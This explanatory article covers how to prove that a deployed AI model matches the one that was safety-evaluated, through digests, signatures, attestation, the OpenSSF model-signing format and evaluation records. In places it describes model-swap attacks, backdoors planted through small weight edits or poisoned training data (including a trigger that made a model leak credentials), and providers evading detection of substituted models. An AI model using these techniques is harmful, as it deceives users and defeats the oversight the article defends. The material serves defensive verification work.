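# Proving that the AI model that was evaluated is the model that ships: signing, evaluation records and attestation

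## What has to match between the model that was evaluated and the model that ships?

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, a government institute or an outside firm runs on an AI model, usually before release, to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. A large language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training. The weights and the model's code together determine its behaviour. Different weights can give different answers, so a test result strictly applies only to the weights that the testers used.

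A model is often released weeks after it was evaluated, and by different people. Anyone who reads in a published report that a model refused to help with a dangerous task has to assume that the files on the server are the ones the testers used. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a workshop on the problem in May 2026, explains in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that proof of the running version would let an auditor see whether it is the model that third parties evaluated or a modified one to which their results no longer apply. The techniques for proving this come mostly from computer security and include file fingerprints, digital signatures and processors that report what they have loaded.

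### Where the files can change

Suppose a developer is preparing an ordinary release. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments, and several late ones are candidates for release. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, produces more candidates. The developer picks checkpoint B and gives testers two weeks with it. In the second week, the post-training team notices that B refuses harmless medical questions and trains it a little further, producing B2. The testers' report on B goes to the people who approve releases. They approve "the model", meaning B, but the release engineers take that to mean B2.

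The serving team then converts the model's files. It rounds each weight from 16 bits to 8 to save memory (quantization), splits the result across several processors, and packages it with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. These files together make up the artifact, and changing the tokenizer can alter answers even if every weight stays the same. Servers then load copies of the artifact, and when they are busy, a router may send some requests to a lighter variant. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists such rerouting and cost-cutting among the reasons for model substitution, in which a provider covertly serves a model other than the one it advertises.

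Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can still be changed after they leave the developer. Companies that take models from public repositories rarely keep records of how they alter them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), and many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or who has modified it.

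A model can change without an attacker's involvement and keep the same product name. To identify it, the developer has to freeze a version that others can be compared with. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, point out that integrity checks are much harder during training than on a served model, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable reference to compare them with. The obvious version to freeze first is the checkpoint that goes to the testers.

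### Digests, trees, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, even for a file of several hundred gigabytes. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in the standard encoding. Nobody knows a practical method for finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice equal digests mean equal files. Unequal digests show that the files differ, but not how differently the models behave. An 8-bit copy that behaves almost exactly like the original has a completely different digest, and so does an unrelated model.

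To check one part of a file against an ordinary digest, the checker has to read the whole file. A Merkle tree lets the checker verify that part without reading the rest. Suppose the weights are split into four blocks, A, B, C and D, and each block is hashed. Hashing the digests of A and B together gives H(AB), hashing those of C and D together gives H(CD), and hashing these two results together gives the root, which represents the whole file. Someone who holds only block C can check that it belongs to the file by hashing it, hashing the result with the digest of D to get H(CD), hashing that with H(AB), and comparing the outcome with the published root. This check needs two extra digests, those of D and H(AB). The number of extra digests grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks, so a file of about a million blocks needs 20, or 640 bytes.

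The developer adds a digital signature because a digest alone does not show who vouches for a file. The developer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the digest 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and find the remainder 4, which matches the digest. If somebody replaces the file and the new digest is 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. A successful check shows that a holder of the private key approved the digest, but the check also passes if that holder deliberately signs the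 wrong file.

The last basic tool is for checking what runs on a machine that someone else operates. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine that the processor protects, whose memory the operator cannot read or change by ordinary means. Suppose a hospital rents a model on a cloud company's server and wants to know that the server runs the artifact with digest d. At start-up, the hardware hashes the software it loads and records the result. That software hashes the model files and adds the result to the record, which the chip signs with a key the manufacturer built in. The signed record is called an attestation. The hospital compares the digests in it with its reference values, the digests it expects, and sends patient data only if they match.

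A model's owner can use the same check to control where the model runs, by shipping encrypted weights and releasing the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches. The security company OPAQUE has published a standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips, so it shows the procedure but does not test the security. Any such arrangement also requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes, and typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

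### Four claims about one digest

Let d be the digest of one artifact. An evaluation tells a user something about the answer on the screen only if all of these hold:

1. The evaluation ran on d.
2. The approval names d.
3. The server loaded d.
4. The answer came from d.

The invented release above breaks the chain almost everywhere, even though everyone involved could sincerely report that their own step had gone well. The testers evaluated B. The approval referred only to "the model" and gave no digest. The servers loaded an 8-bit copy of B2, a file nobody had tested.

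Evidence for the four claims also sits with different people. Testers can record which files they ran, but many outside testers never get the files, only a connection to the developer's servers. The release managers hold the approval. Only the operator of the servers sees what they load. The claim about the answer is the hardest for anyone but the operator to check, since a server can load d and the reply can still come from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that a provider could route the request to a cheaper model, or someone with server access could tamper with the text on its way out, and that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the tested model is the one in service.

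If the developer evaluates the 16-bit files but serves a version converted to 8-bit, no single d satisfies all four claims, even in an honest release. The developer can either evaluate the converted files or find a way to show that one artifact derives from the other.

All four claims concern identity. They don't cover the quality of the tests or anything surrounding the artifact. Even if every weight matches, an attacker could replace the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts in front of every conversation) with one that contains the trigger for a hidden behaviour, a gap that Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote.

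### Two public mismatches

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta gave Llama 4 Maverick's score as 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from what Meta called "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users mistook it for the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

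LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said it would add the downloadable version to the site. It also said that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the comparisons show longer and more heavily formatted answers.

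Whether this was deception is open to argument. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, whose text is milder than its headline, points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But Meta had not said that the results did not apply to the model people could download. The motive hardly matters for the four claims, because Meta released a different artifact from the one that was evaluated. If the leaderboard entry had included a digest of the evaluated model, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have detected the difference without reading any of the model's answers.

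The o3 case involves a closed model and better numbers. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, maintains ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. In December 2024 it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same set the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports. (At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.)

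OpenAI confirmed that the two were different, and ARC Prize added a note to that effect to its original post on the December result. Its later analysis gives five differences:

- The production o3 is a different model from the preview.
- It accepts images, where the preview handled only text.
- It runs with less computing power per question than the preview had available.
- OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training and did not train the public o3 directly on ARC-AGI.
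- OpenAI tuned the public o3 for chat and product use.

Four of these would normally mean different weights, which a digest would show as a mismatch. A digest would not show the limit on computing power. An operator can load the right files, allow the model less reasoning time than the testers did, and get worse answers. The fall from 76% to 41% therefore cannot be used to measure what changed in the weights, and a record containing only a digest would have missed part of the explanation. An outsider also could not have checked a digest of o3 the way a Llama user could check one of Llama, because OpenAI does not release the files.

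### The malicious version

Banerjee and Aarne worry about a deliberate mismatch. In what they call a model swap attack, an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and then replaces the legitimate weights with it. They propose checksums of the weights as the most promising defence. Developers would sign checkpoints and verify their provenance at each stage of development. They also propose approval by more than one person before deployment and periodic checks that the served model still matches a reference hash, ideally over a hardware-enforced channel.

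Their primary concern is poisoned training data, not a swap. A signature does not help against poisoning, since the developer would sign the poisoned checkpoint in good faith. They cite a real case of poisoning, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They cite no case of a malicious swap, at a frontier developer or anywhere else. Maverick and o3 are not examples, because both developers acknowledged the difference and nobody has shown malice. On this evidence, a malicious swap at a frontier developer is a threat without a documented incident. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent swap would leave the product looking normal, and outsiders currently have few means of noticing it.

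Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct edits to the weights, which they argue leave clear forensic signatures. In their examples, pruning sets weights to zero, which is easy to see, and adding random noise raises the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Developers who log the loss at every checkpoint would notice the jump.

Both examples damage the model, which makes them detectable. An attacker who wants a working model with one hidden behaviour has good reason to keep the loss unchanged. Some edits are also very small. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, by altering the built-in memory that some newer models use for recall. In a controlled experiment, the changes touched about 0.02% of the parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden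 falls on enterprises*. The figure does not prove that a loss curve would have missed the edit, but it is a reason not to call weight edits in general "easy to detect". Banerjee and Aarne themselves doubt that tests of a model's behaviour would uncover even a basic backdoor.

Their argument also depends on a trustworthy logged checkpoint to compare with. A developer who has one can catch any edit, however subtle, by comparing digests. This supports their proposal better than the forensic traces do.

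### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Retesting the released model cannot replace cryptographic checks, even if its scores match those of the evaluated model. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper on open-weight models, quoted by Help Net Security, that behavioural tests, however many, show how an artifact behaves but cannot establish what it is. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A released model could therefore match the evaluated model's benchmark scores but have weaker safeguards.

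Testing can miss a substituted model that behaves differently only on rare prompts. Suppose the substitute differs from the original only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears by chance in one prompt in a million. Ten thousand test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. If the attacker picks a long random string as the trigger, the chance is effectively zero. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, built such a trigger into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and one rented processor. Inside a coding tool, the altered model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

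Cai and colleagues tested the milder case, in which a provider substitutes a quantized copy to save money. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% at telling different models apart. A statistical test that compares whole distributions of answers did little better on the smaller models. It usually detected the quantized copy about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would falsely flag an honest provider. It did better on larger models, unless the provider mixed genuine and substituted answers. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

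These experiments date from April 2025, and auditors have since devised sharper tests. *CertClaim* (2026) reviews several recent ones and finds that they compare a service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration. They can therefore also wrongly flag an honest provider that changes its deployment, for instance with a new system prompt.

Inspecting the weights directly does not necessarily show whether two models are identical either. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which checks whether two models share an origin, relies partly on patterns that survive fine-tuning. This helps in tracing a model's ancestry, but it is a drawback here because a tampered copy of the evaluated model shares the original's ancestry.

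Behaviour is still good evidence of a mismatch. Users noticed, without checking a digest, that the public Maverick lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. A large enough difference in behaviour under the same settings shows that something has changed, but the artifact may still be different when the behaviour is similar.

The same limit applies to the tools that have followed the October paper. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a suite for assessing and reducing model risks that it developed with Microsoft and other partners. It also reports that the two companies' risk taxonomy is now part of a public safety leaderboard. A score from the suite or the leaderboard describes only the copy that was tested. The October paper therefore advises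 companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file they received is the file originally published. If the model has no signature, it advises them to record the model's integrity as an open risk. A signature on the release cannot by itself show that the publisher ran its evaluations on that same file.

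## How do a hash manifest and a signature identify a model?

A model's signature may have to cover hundreds of files and several terabytes of data. OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, is an open format designed for this. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led its development at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security.

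Maruseac, Major and Wickens (2024), in *Signing ML Artifacts*, submitted the underlying proposal to the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, as a request for comments. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released a signing library on 4 April 2025. They pointed out that model hubs, the sites where people download models, gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned the library's signature format into a specification, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Coalition's governing board approved the final paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025), on 29 September. OASIS Open (2025) announced its publication on 18 November in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for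 AI Model Signing*.

### Why sign a list

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why packing a whole model into one file and signing it, as publishers of operating systems do with disc images, works badly for models. After changing one small configuration file, the developer would have to sign and redistribute the entire package, and a user who needed only part of it would still have to download and hash all of it.

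Signing every file separately solves that problem, but it would let somebody combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of an earlier one. Every signature would be valid even though the developer never released that combination.

In OMS, the developer signs a manifest, which lists the model's files and the digest of each. One signature covers the whole set, and each file can still be checked against its own digest. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions hubs that offer the same model in several file formats, where a user may want to check only the format they load.

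### What goes into the signature file

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. The developer saves the 2 TB of weights as 400 files of 5 GB each. The folder also holds configuration and tokenizer files, which are signed the same way but are small enough to leave out of the arithmetic. The developer runs the library's signing command on the folder, and the library builds the signature in layers, starting with the innermost.

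The library first computes the digests, either by hashing each file whole or by cutting large files into pieces, called shards, and hashing each shard. It supports SHA-256 and, as alternatives, the BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 families. Hashing whole files with SHA-256 gives 400 digests of 32 bytes each for the trillion-parameter model.

Next, the manifest pairs each digest with the path of its file. The entry for file 137, for example, contains the file's name and its 64-character digest. The library can also hash the digests together into a single root digest, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

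The library then writes the manifest into a statement in in-toto, an open format for claims about software. The statement's subject is the thing the claim is about, and its predicate is the content of the claim. In the library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, the file list is in the predicate. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's site, gives the model's root digest as the subject. The package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), instead describes the subjects as the list of paths and digests. The project changed its format shortly before version 1.0, so the package page may describe the older layout. The signature covers the whole list in both layouts.

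The fourth layer is an envelope in the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format. It holds the statement, a label for the statement's type, and the signature, so the developer doesn't have to publish the manifest and its signature as two files that could become separated.

The outermost layer is a bundle in the format used by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. Depending on how the developer signed, this is a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a public log. The library saves the bundle next to the model as a small file, usually called model.sig. Because this leaves the model's own files unchanged, the same method works for any model format.

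The root digest is the natural choice for the digest d in the four claims about evaluation and release, but it depends on more than the model's bytes. Two people with identical weights get different roots if one hashes whole files and the other hashes 1 GB shards, or if they use different hash functions or lists of ignored files. The signature therefore records the hashing settings, and the library reads them when it verifies. Anyone who records a root digest elsewhere, such as in an evaluation report, has to use the same settings or record their own. Red Hat engineers maintain a version of the library with a command that prints only the digest, and securesign's *Model Transparency* notes that this command ignores the same files as the signing command.

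### How long hashing takes

At 2 GB per second, a single stream hashes the 2 TB in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With 16 parallel streams, each hashes 25 files, or 125 GB, in about one minute, provided the storage can supply 32 GB per second. Signing adds almost no time, because the developer signs the manifest and not the weights.

Published measurements suggest that storage speed usually limits how fast models this large can be hashed. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, hashed a 2.2 TB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, stored mostly in 5 GB files. Hashing took about 1,940 seconds at almost every shard size, which Schrock attributed to disk speed. That is about 1.1 GB per second, so the trillion-parameter model would take about 29 minutes on the same machine.

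Shard size matters much more for the manifest. The manifest for Llama was roughly 700 MB with shards of about 1 MB, but only 0.5 MB with shards of about 2 GB. Schrock's follow-up, *change default shard size to 1GB* (2025), raised the library's default from about 1 MB to 1 GB and cut manifests by 99.9%. The Llama figures imply about 335 bytes per entry, so a list of 400 whole files would need less than 150 kB.

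Shard size also affects speed on smaller models, which fit in a computer's memory. Schrock hashed Falcon-7B in 10 seconds with 1 MB shards, 1.6 seconds with 2 GB shards and 7.3 seconds with 10 GB shards. The 10 GB shards were probably slower than the 2 GB ones because there were too few to keep all the processors busy. An older version of Sigstore's instructions reports signing times for the same 14 GB model from a single run. A machine with 48 virtual processors took 12.2 seconds with a serial method and 2.1 seconds with a parallel one. A machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory took about two minutes with either method.

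This overhead is trivial for a developer that signs a release once, but a server operator who wants to check the files every time a machine loads them may find an extra half hour of file reading harder to accept.

### What makes a check fail

Verification runs through the layers in the opposite direction:

1. The library opens the bundle and checks that the signature comes from the key or identity that the verifier named.
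2. It checks the signature against the statement in the envelope.
3. It extracts the expected digests from the statement.
4. It hashes the files on disk with the recorded settings.
5. It compares the two lists, and the check passes only if every entry matches.

Suppose someone changes one weight in file 137. At most two bytes out of two trillion differ, but the file's digest changes completely, and so does the root. The other 399 digests stay the same. If the attacker leaves model.sig alone, the signature is still valid because it covers the original list. The check fails at step 5, where the library finds that file 137 doesn't match. With 1 GB shards, the library could locate the change to within one-fifth of the file.

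A more careful attacker also updates file 137's digest in the list. The list then matches the files, but the old signature no longer matches the list, so the check fails at step 2.

The attacker can also sign the new list with their own key. The files, list and signature then match, so a verifier who accepts whichever key comes in the bundle would accept the altered model. The check fails only if the verifier requires the developer's key. Sigstore's documentation gives default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because nobody can choose in advance whom the verifier should trust.

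A missing file also makes the check fail. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted its configuration file and got the error "Signature mismatch". A user who downloads a model in only one of several formats therefore has to tell the library to ignore the others. Extra files cause a failure too, unless the verifier chooses to ignore them.

The verification software can also have bugs. Sigstore's *Releases* reports that version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in the command-line tool that made it also print that verification had passed, and return the success code, after a verification failed. An automated pipeline relying on that code would have accepted an altered model.

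### Keys, certificates, devices and logins

OMS supports several ways of signing, and they tell a verifier different things about who signed.

| How the developer signs | What the verifier needs beforehand | What a valid signature shows about the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The public key, from a trusted source | Somebody with access to the private key signed. |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate, from a trusted source | The same. The name on the certificate is only the signer's own claim. |
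| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate | Somebody with access to a key that the authority had certified under that name signed. |
| Hardware device through PKCS #11 | The device's public key or certificate | Somebody who could operate the device signed. |
| Sigstore | The expected login identity and its provider | A person or automated job that could log in as that identity signed. |

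A key pair is the simplest option. The developer creates it with two commands, publishes the public key and has to protect the private key for as long as people rely on the pair. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models with signatures that can't be distinguished from the developer's.

A certificate attaches a name to a key, and is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. This is why Red Hat warns that many organisations discourage self-signed certificates. A company that already runs its own certificate authority can also use it for models.

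PKCS #11 is a standard way for software to use keys held in hardware, from USB security keys to the larger modules that banks use. The library sends the data to the device, and the device returns a signature. The private key normally never leaves the hardware, so an intruder cannot copy it from a disk. Under Sigstore's instructions, the user exports the device's public key and then runs the same check as for an ordinary key pair, so the verifier cannot tell that the private key is held in hardware. The verifier has to trust the developer's statement that it is, or rely on an audit to confirm it.

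With Sigstore, developers don't need a long-lived signing key. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the login provider issues a short-lived token confirming their identity. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the token and issues a certificate that names this identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The library signs the model, and Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, a public transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that verifiers can still check the signature after the certificate expires because the developer publishes the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

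The verifier has to specify both the signer's identity and the identity provider. A model signed through a GitHub login fails the check if the verifier names Google as the provider (hsiangjenli, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*).

An automated job can also have an identity. On GitHub's automation service, this identity contains the repository, the path of the script that ran and the branch of the code. A verifier can therefore require a signature from the release script on the main branch, which is more specific than requiring one from anyone at the company. However, that signature doesn't show who started the script or last edited it.

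Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer would rather not look after keys and replace them when they leak. This seems right for most people who upload models. But Sigstore shifts the risk from the key to the login, so a thief who takes over the account can sign as its owner. The log records such a signature, but someone has to look for it, so the project advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A company can also run a private copy of Sigstore, but verifiers then have to trust the signer's own certificate authority and log.

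### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has the most complete deployment. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and claims that it was the first major hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on the website. To check a signed model, a user installs the library, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs the verification command.

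In NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same online service as the catalogue. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who kept an earlier copy of the certificate, or who compared its fingerprint with one obtained elsewhere, would notice the replacement.

NVIDIA demonstrates the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy. To check whether the weights are the ones Meta released, a user would need a signature or digest from Meta.

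Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, has tried signing models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes the prototype, which signs a model under the uploader's identity on the hub. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the result, and access controls determine who may sign for an organisation. Users who don't trust the displayed result can verify the signature themselves.

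The Kaggle design is convenient, but users still have to trust the hub. The hub confirms who the uploader is, so a compromised hub could confirm a false identity. The design does protect users against impostor accounts and copies altered after they leave the hub. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. That holds if the developer signs before uploading and the user checks the signature against the developer's own identity.

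NVIDIA signs models just before publication and Kaggle's prototype signs them during upload, rather than at the end of training. The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication, and to add a second signature on publication. The early signature is more useful for comparing an evaluated model with a released one, because evaluation usually happens between training and publication.

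Insiders at AI developers have reportedly sabotaged models. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI and now works on security at OpenAI, mentions cases of interns who corrupted checkpoints from other interns' training runs. Training then resumed from the damaged files and produced less accurate models. He names no company. The cases show that a person with ordinary access can tamper with a checkpoint, but they were attacks on training and aren't evidence that anyone has swapped a model after its evaluation.

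Signing is little used beyond these two hubs. In the interview, which OpenSSF published in July 2026, Maruseac described signature checks inside frameworks such as PyTorch as a future step. With these checks, a framework would refuse to load a model with a bad signature. He also listed Ollama, a tool that downloads models and runs them on a user's own computer, among the places where signing still had to be added. He said that several Hugging Face accounts offer models called Llama, and that some belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name does not prove where a model came from. Red Hat offers a preview of its own build of the library, which PyPI (2026) lists as updated in April 2026.

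None of this shows how many people verify what they download. NVIDIA explains how to check a signature but doesn't report how often anyone does. The Kaggle design seems to be based on the assumption that most users will rely on the hub's badge.

The latest version of the library in Sigstore's release notes is 1.1.1, from October 2025. Its package page still labels it "Alpha", although the project called version 1.0 its first stable release. In July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. For version 2, the group wanted to put several signed statements about a model into one file, including evaluation results and records of the model's conversion from one version to another, but it had not yet settled on a format.

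### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature does not show that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. Google says that users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

*OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) recalls the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, whose backdoored libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid digital signature. Pearcy's company, HiddenLayer, sells a scanner that looks for malicious code in models, so it has an interest in concluding that customers need scanning as well as signing. The conclusion is still correct for the code that comes with a model, but scanning reveals much less about the weights.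 Maruseac says nobody can tell from looking at weights whether a model is malicious.

A valid signature also doesn't cover files outside the manifest. By default, the library ignores the hidden files of the version-control system Git, and the signer can exclude any other path. Excluding a README file is harmless, but if the signer excludes a script that runs when the model loads, an attacker can rewrite that script and the check will still pass. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer ignored, and the library can skip the same files automatically during verification. Verifiers should therefore read that list before relying on the result. The option to ignore unsigned files carries a similar risk, because an attacker could add a file that the serving software loads.

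A signature doesn't expire when a newer version of the model is released, so a host could offer last year's version, with its genuine signature, to a user who expects the current one. To detect this, the user needs the digest of the version they want.

A signature does not show that anybody evaluated the model. If the developer in the invented release signed both B and B2, both signatures would be valid, even though the testers had evaluated only B. An OMS signature identifies B2 precisely enough for a test result to refer to it, but somebody still has to write down which digest the testers used and sign that record.

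## How can a record show which artifact each evaluation used?

The tester can link a result to a model by writing the model's digest into the result on the day of the test. The record should also include the prompts, tools and settings, because the same weights can pass or fail a test depending on them. It should be complete enough for someone else to find the same files and repeat the same test.

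### What to write down

Suppose an evaluator asks checkpoint B 500 questions about growing dangerous pathogens, and B refuses 490 of them. A full record of this invented run could contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Mistake or trick it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Root digest 3fa9…, with the hashing settings | Confusing B with another checkpoint of the same name |
| Evaluation code | Git commit 81c2… | Changing the scoring rule later |
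| Dataset | Digest of the 500 questions | Dropping the hard questions |
| Prompts and tools | Digest of the system prompt; no web search | Comparing a bare model with one that can look things up |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, one attempt per question | Comparing one attempt with the best of many |
| Serving software | Engine and version, processor type, 16-bit weights | Blaming the weights for a difference in software |
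| Evaluator | Organisation and signing key | Relying on a result nobody vouches for |
| Date | Start and end of the run | Presenting an old run as a recent one |
| Result | 490 refusals in 500, with a digest of the transcripts | Editing the answers afterwards |

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a hacking task in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so two evaluators could test the same digest and honestly report 10% and 65%.

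If another AI model grades the answers, the evaluator should record that model's digest too, or at least its exact name and the date. A new grader can change the score even if everything else stays the same.

An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret can publish only the dataset's digest and later show the file to an auditor, who hashes it and checks that the digests match. If the questions are easy to guess, the evaluator should add a long random value to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing the guess.

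Developers who have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already have to collect much of the information in the table. Its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". The definition doesn't mention the model's files.

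The record also needs to include how the evaluator learned the digest. An evaluator who has the files can compute it, but one who only has a connection to the developer's servers has to copy it from the developer. An entry of "supplied by the developer" is therefore weaker than "computed by the evaluator", though neither proves that the run took place.

### Which format to use

The in-toto format, which OMS uses for its file lists, suits this record. The artifact's root digest becomes the subject, the other entries become the predicate, and the evaluator signs both together. Anyone with a copy of the model can hash it and look up every signed statement about that digest. If somebody changes the result from 490 to 499 or attaches it to another checkpoint, the signature no longer matches.

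The in-toto project has a predicate for test results, but it is designed for software tests that pass, warn or fail. Evaluators would have to agree on a predicate that also has fields for scores and sampling settings.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance is another in-toto predicate. It describes how an artifact was made, listing the inputs, the build process and the system that ran it. A developer could use it to record that a training job turned checkpoint B and a set of medical conversations into a new checkpoint, but it has no field for a refusal rate.

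An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, also let a publisher include file hashes and performance figures. But the figures don't have to refer to a particular evaluation run, so a publisher could put one checkpoint's scores beside another checkpoint's hash and still produce a valid document.

Many companies keep a model registry, such as the one in the open-source tool MLflow. This is an internal database that links each model version to its training run and metrics. Engineers use registries in their daily work, which is an advantage over a format that somebody has to remember to fill in. But an entry usually identifies a model by name and version number, so an outsider has to trust the company's database to link that number to the right files.

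Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records the test itself in the most detail. Its logs contain the task, the dataset's name, the generation settings, software package versions, the questions and answers, and the scores. They identify the model by the name the evaluator typed in. If a provider replaces the weights behind that name, the logs from before and after the change will contain the same model name.

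The formats can be combined. The evaluator hashes the Inspect log and puts the digest into an in-toto statement whose subject is the artifact. The developer stores the statement in its registry and uses SLSA provenance to record how each checkpoint was produced.

Signatures don't stop anybody from leaving out a bad result. Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among the defences that AI developers need, and a transparency log would expose later deletions, but not a run that nobody entered. A developer can partly address this by requiring an entry before each run starts, so that an abandoned test leaves an entry without a result.

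### Three checkpoints and one release

In the invented release from earlier, the developer sent B to testers and then retrained it because it refused harmless medical questions. Call the retrained checkpoint C, and add an earlier candidate, A. Suppose C ships in the same 16-bit format as the others, so that only the training differs. The developer's log contains these results:

| Test | Subject of the signed statement | Result |
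|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking tasks | A | Solved 6 |
| 500 pathogen questions | B | Refused 490 |
| Two weeks of attacks by outside testers | B | Three ways around the refusals |
| 2,000 harmful prompts sent to the input filter | The filter | Blocked 1,960 |

The filter is a separate program that checks a user's prompt before the model receives it, so it has its own digest.

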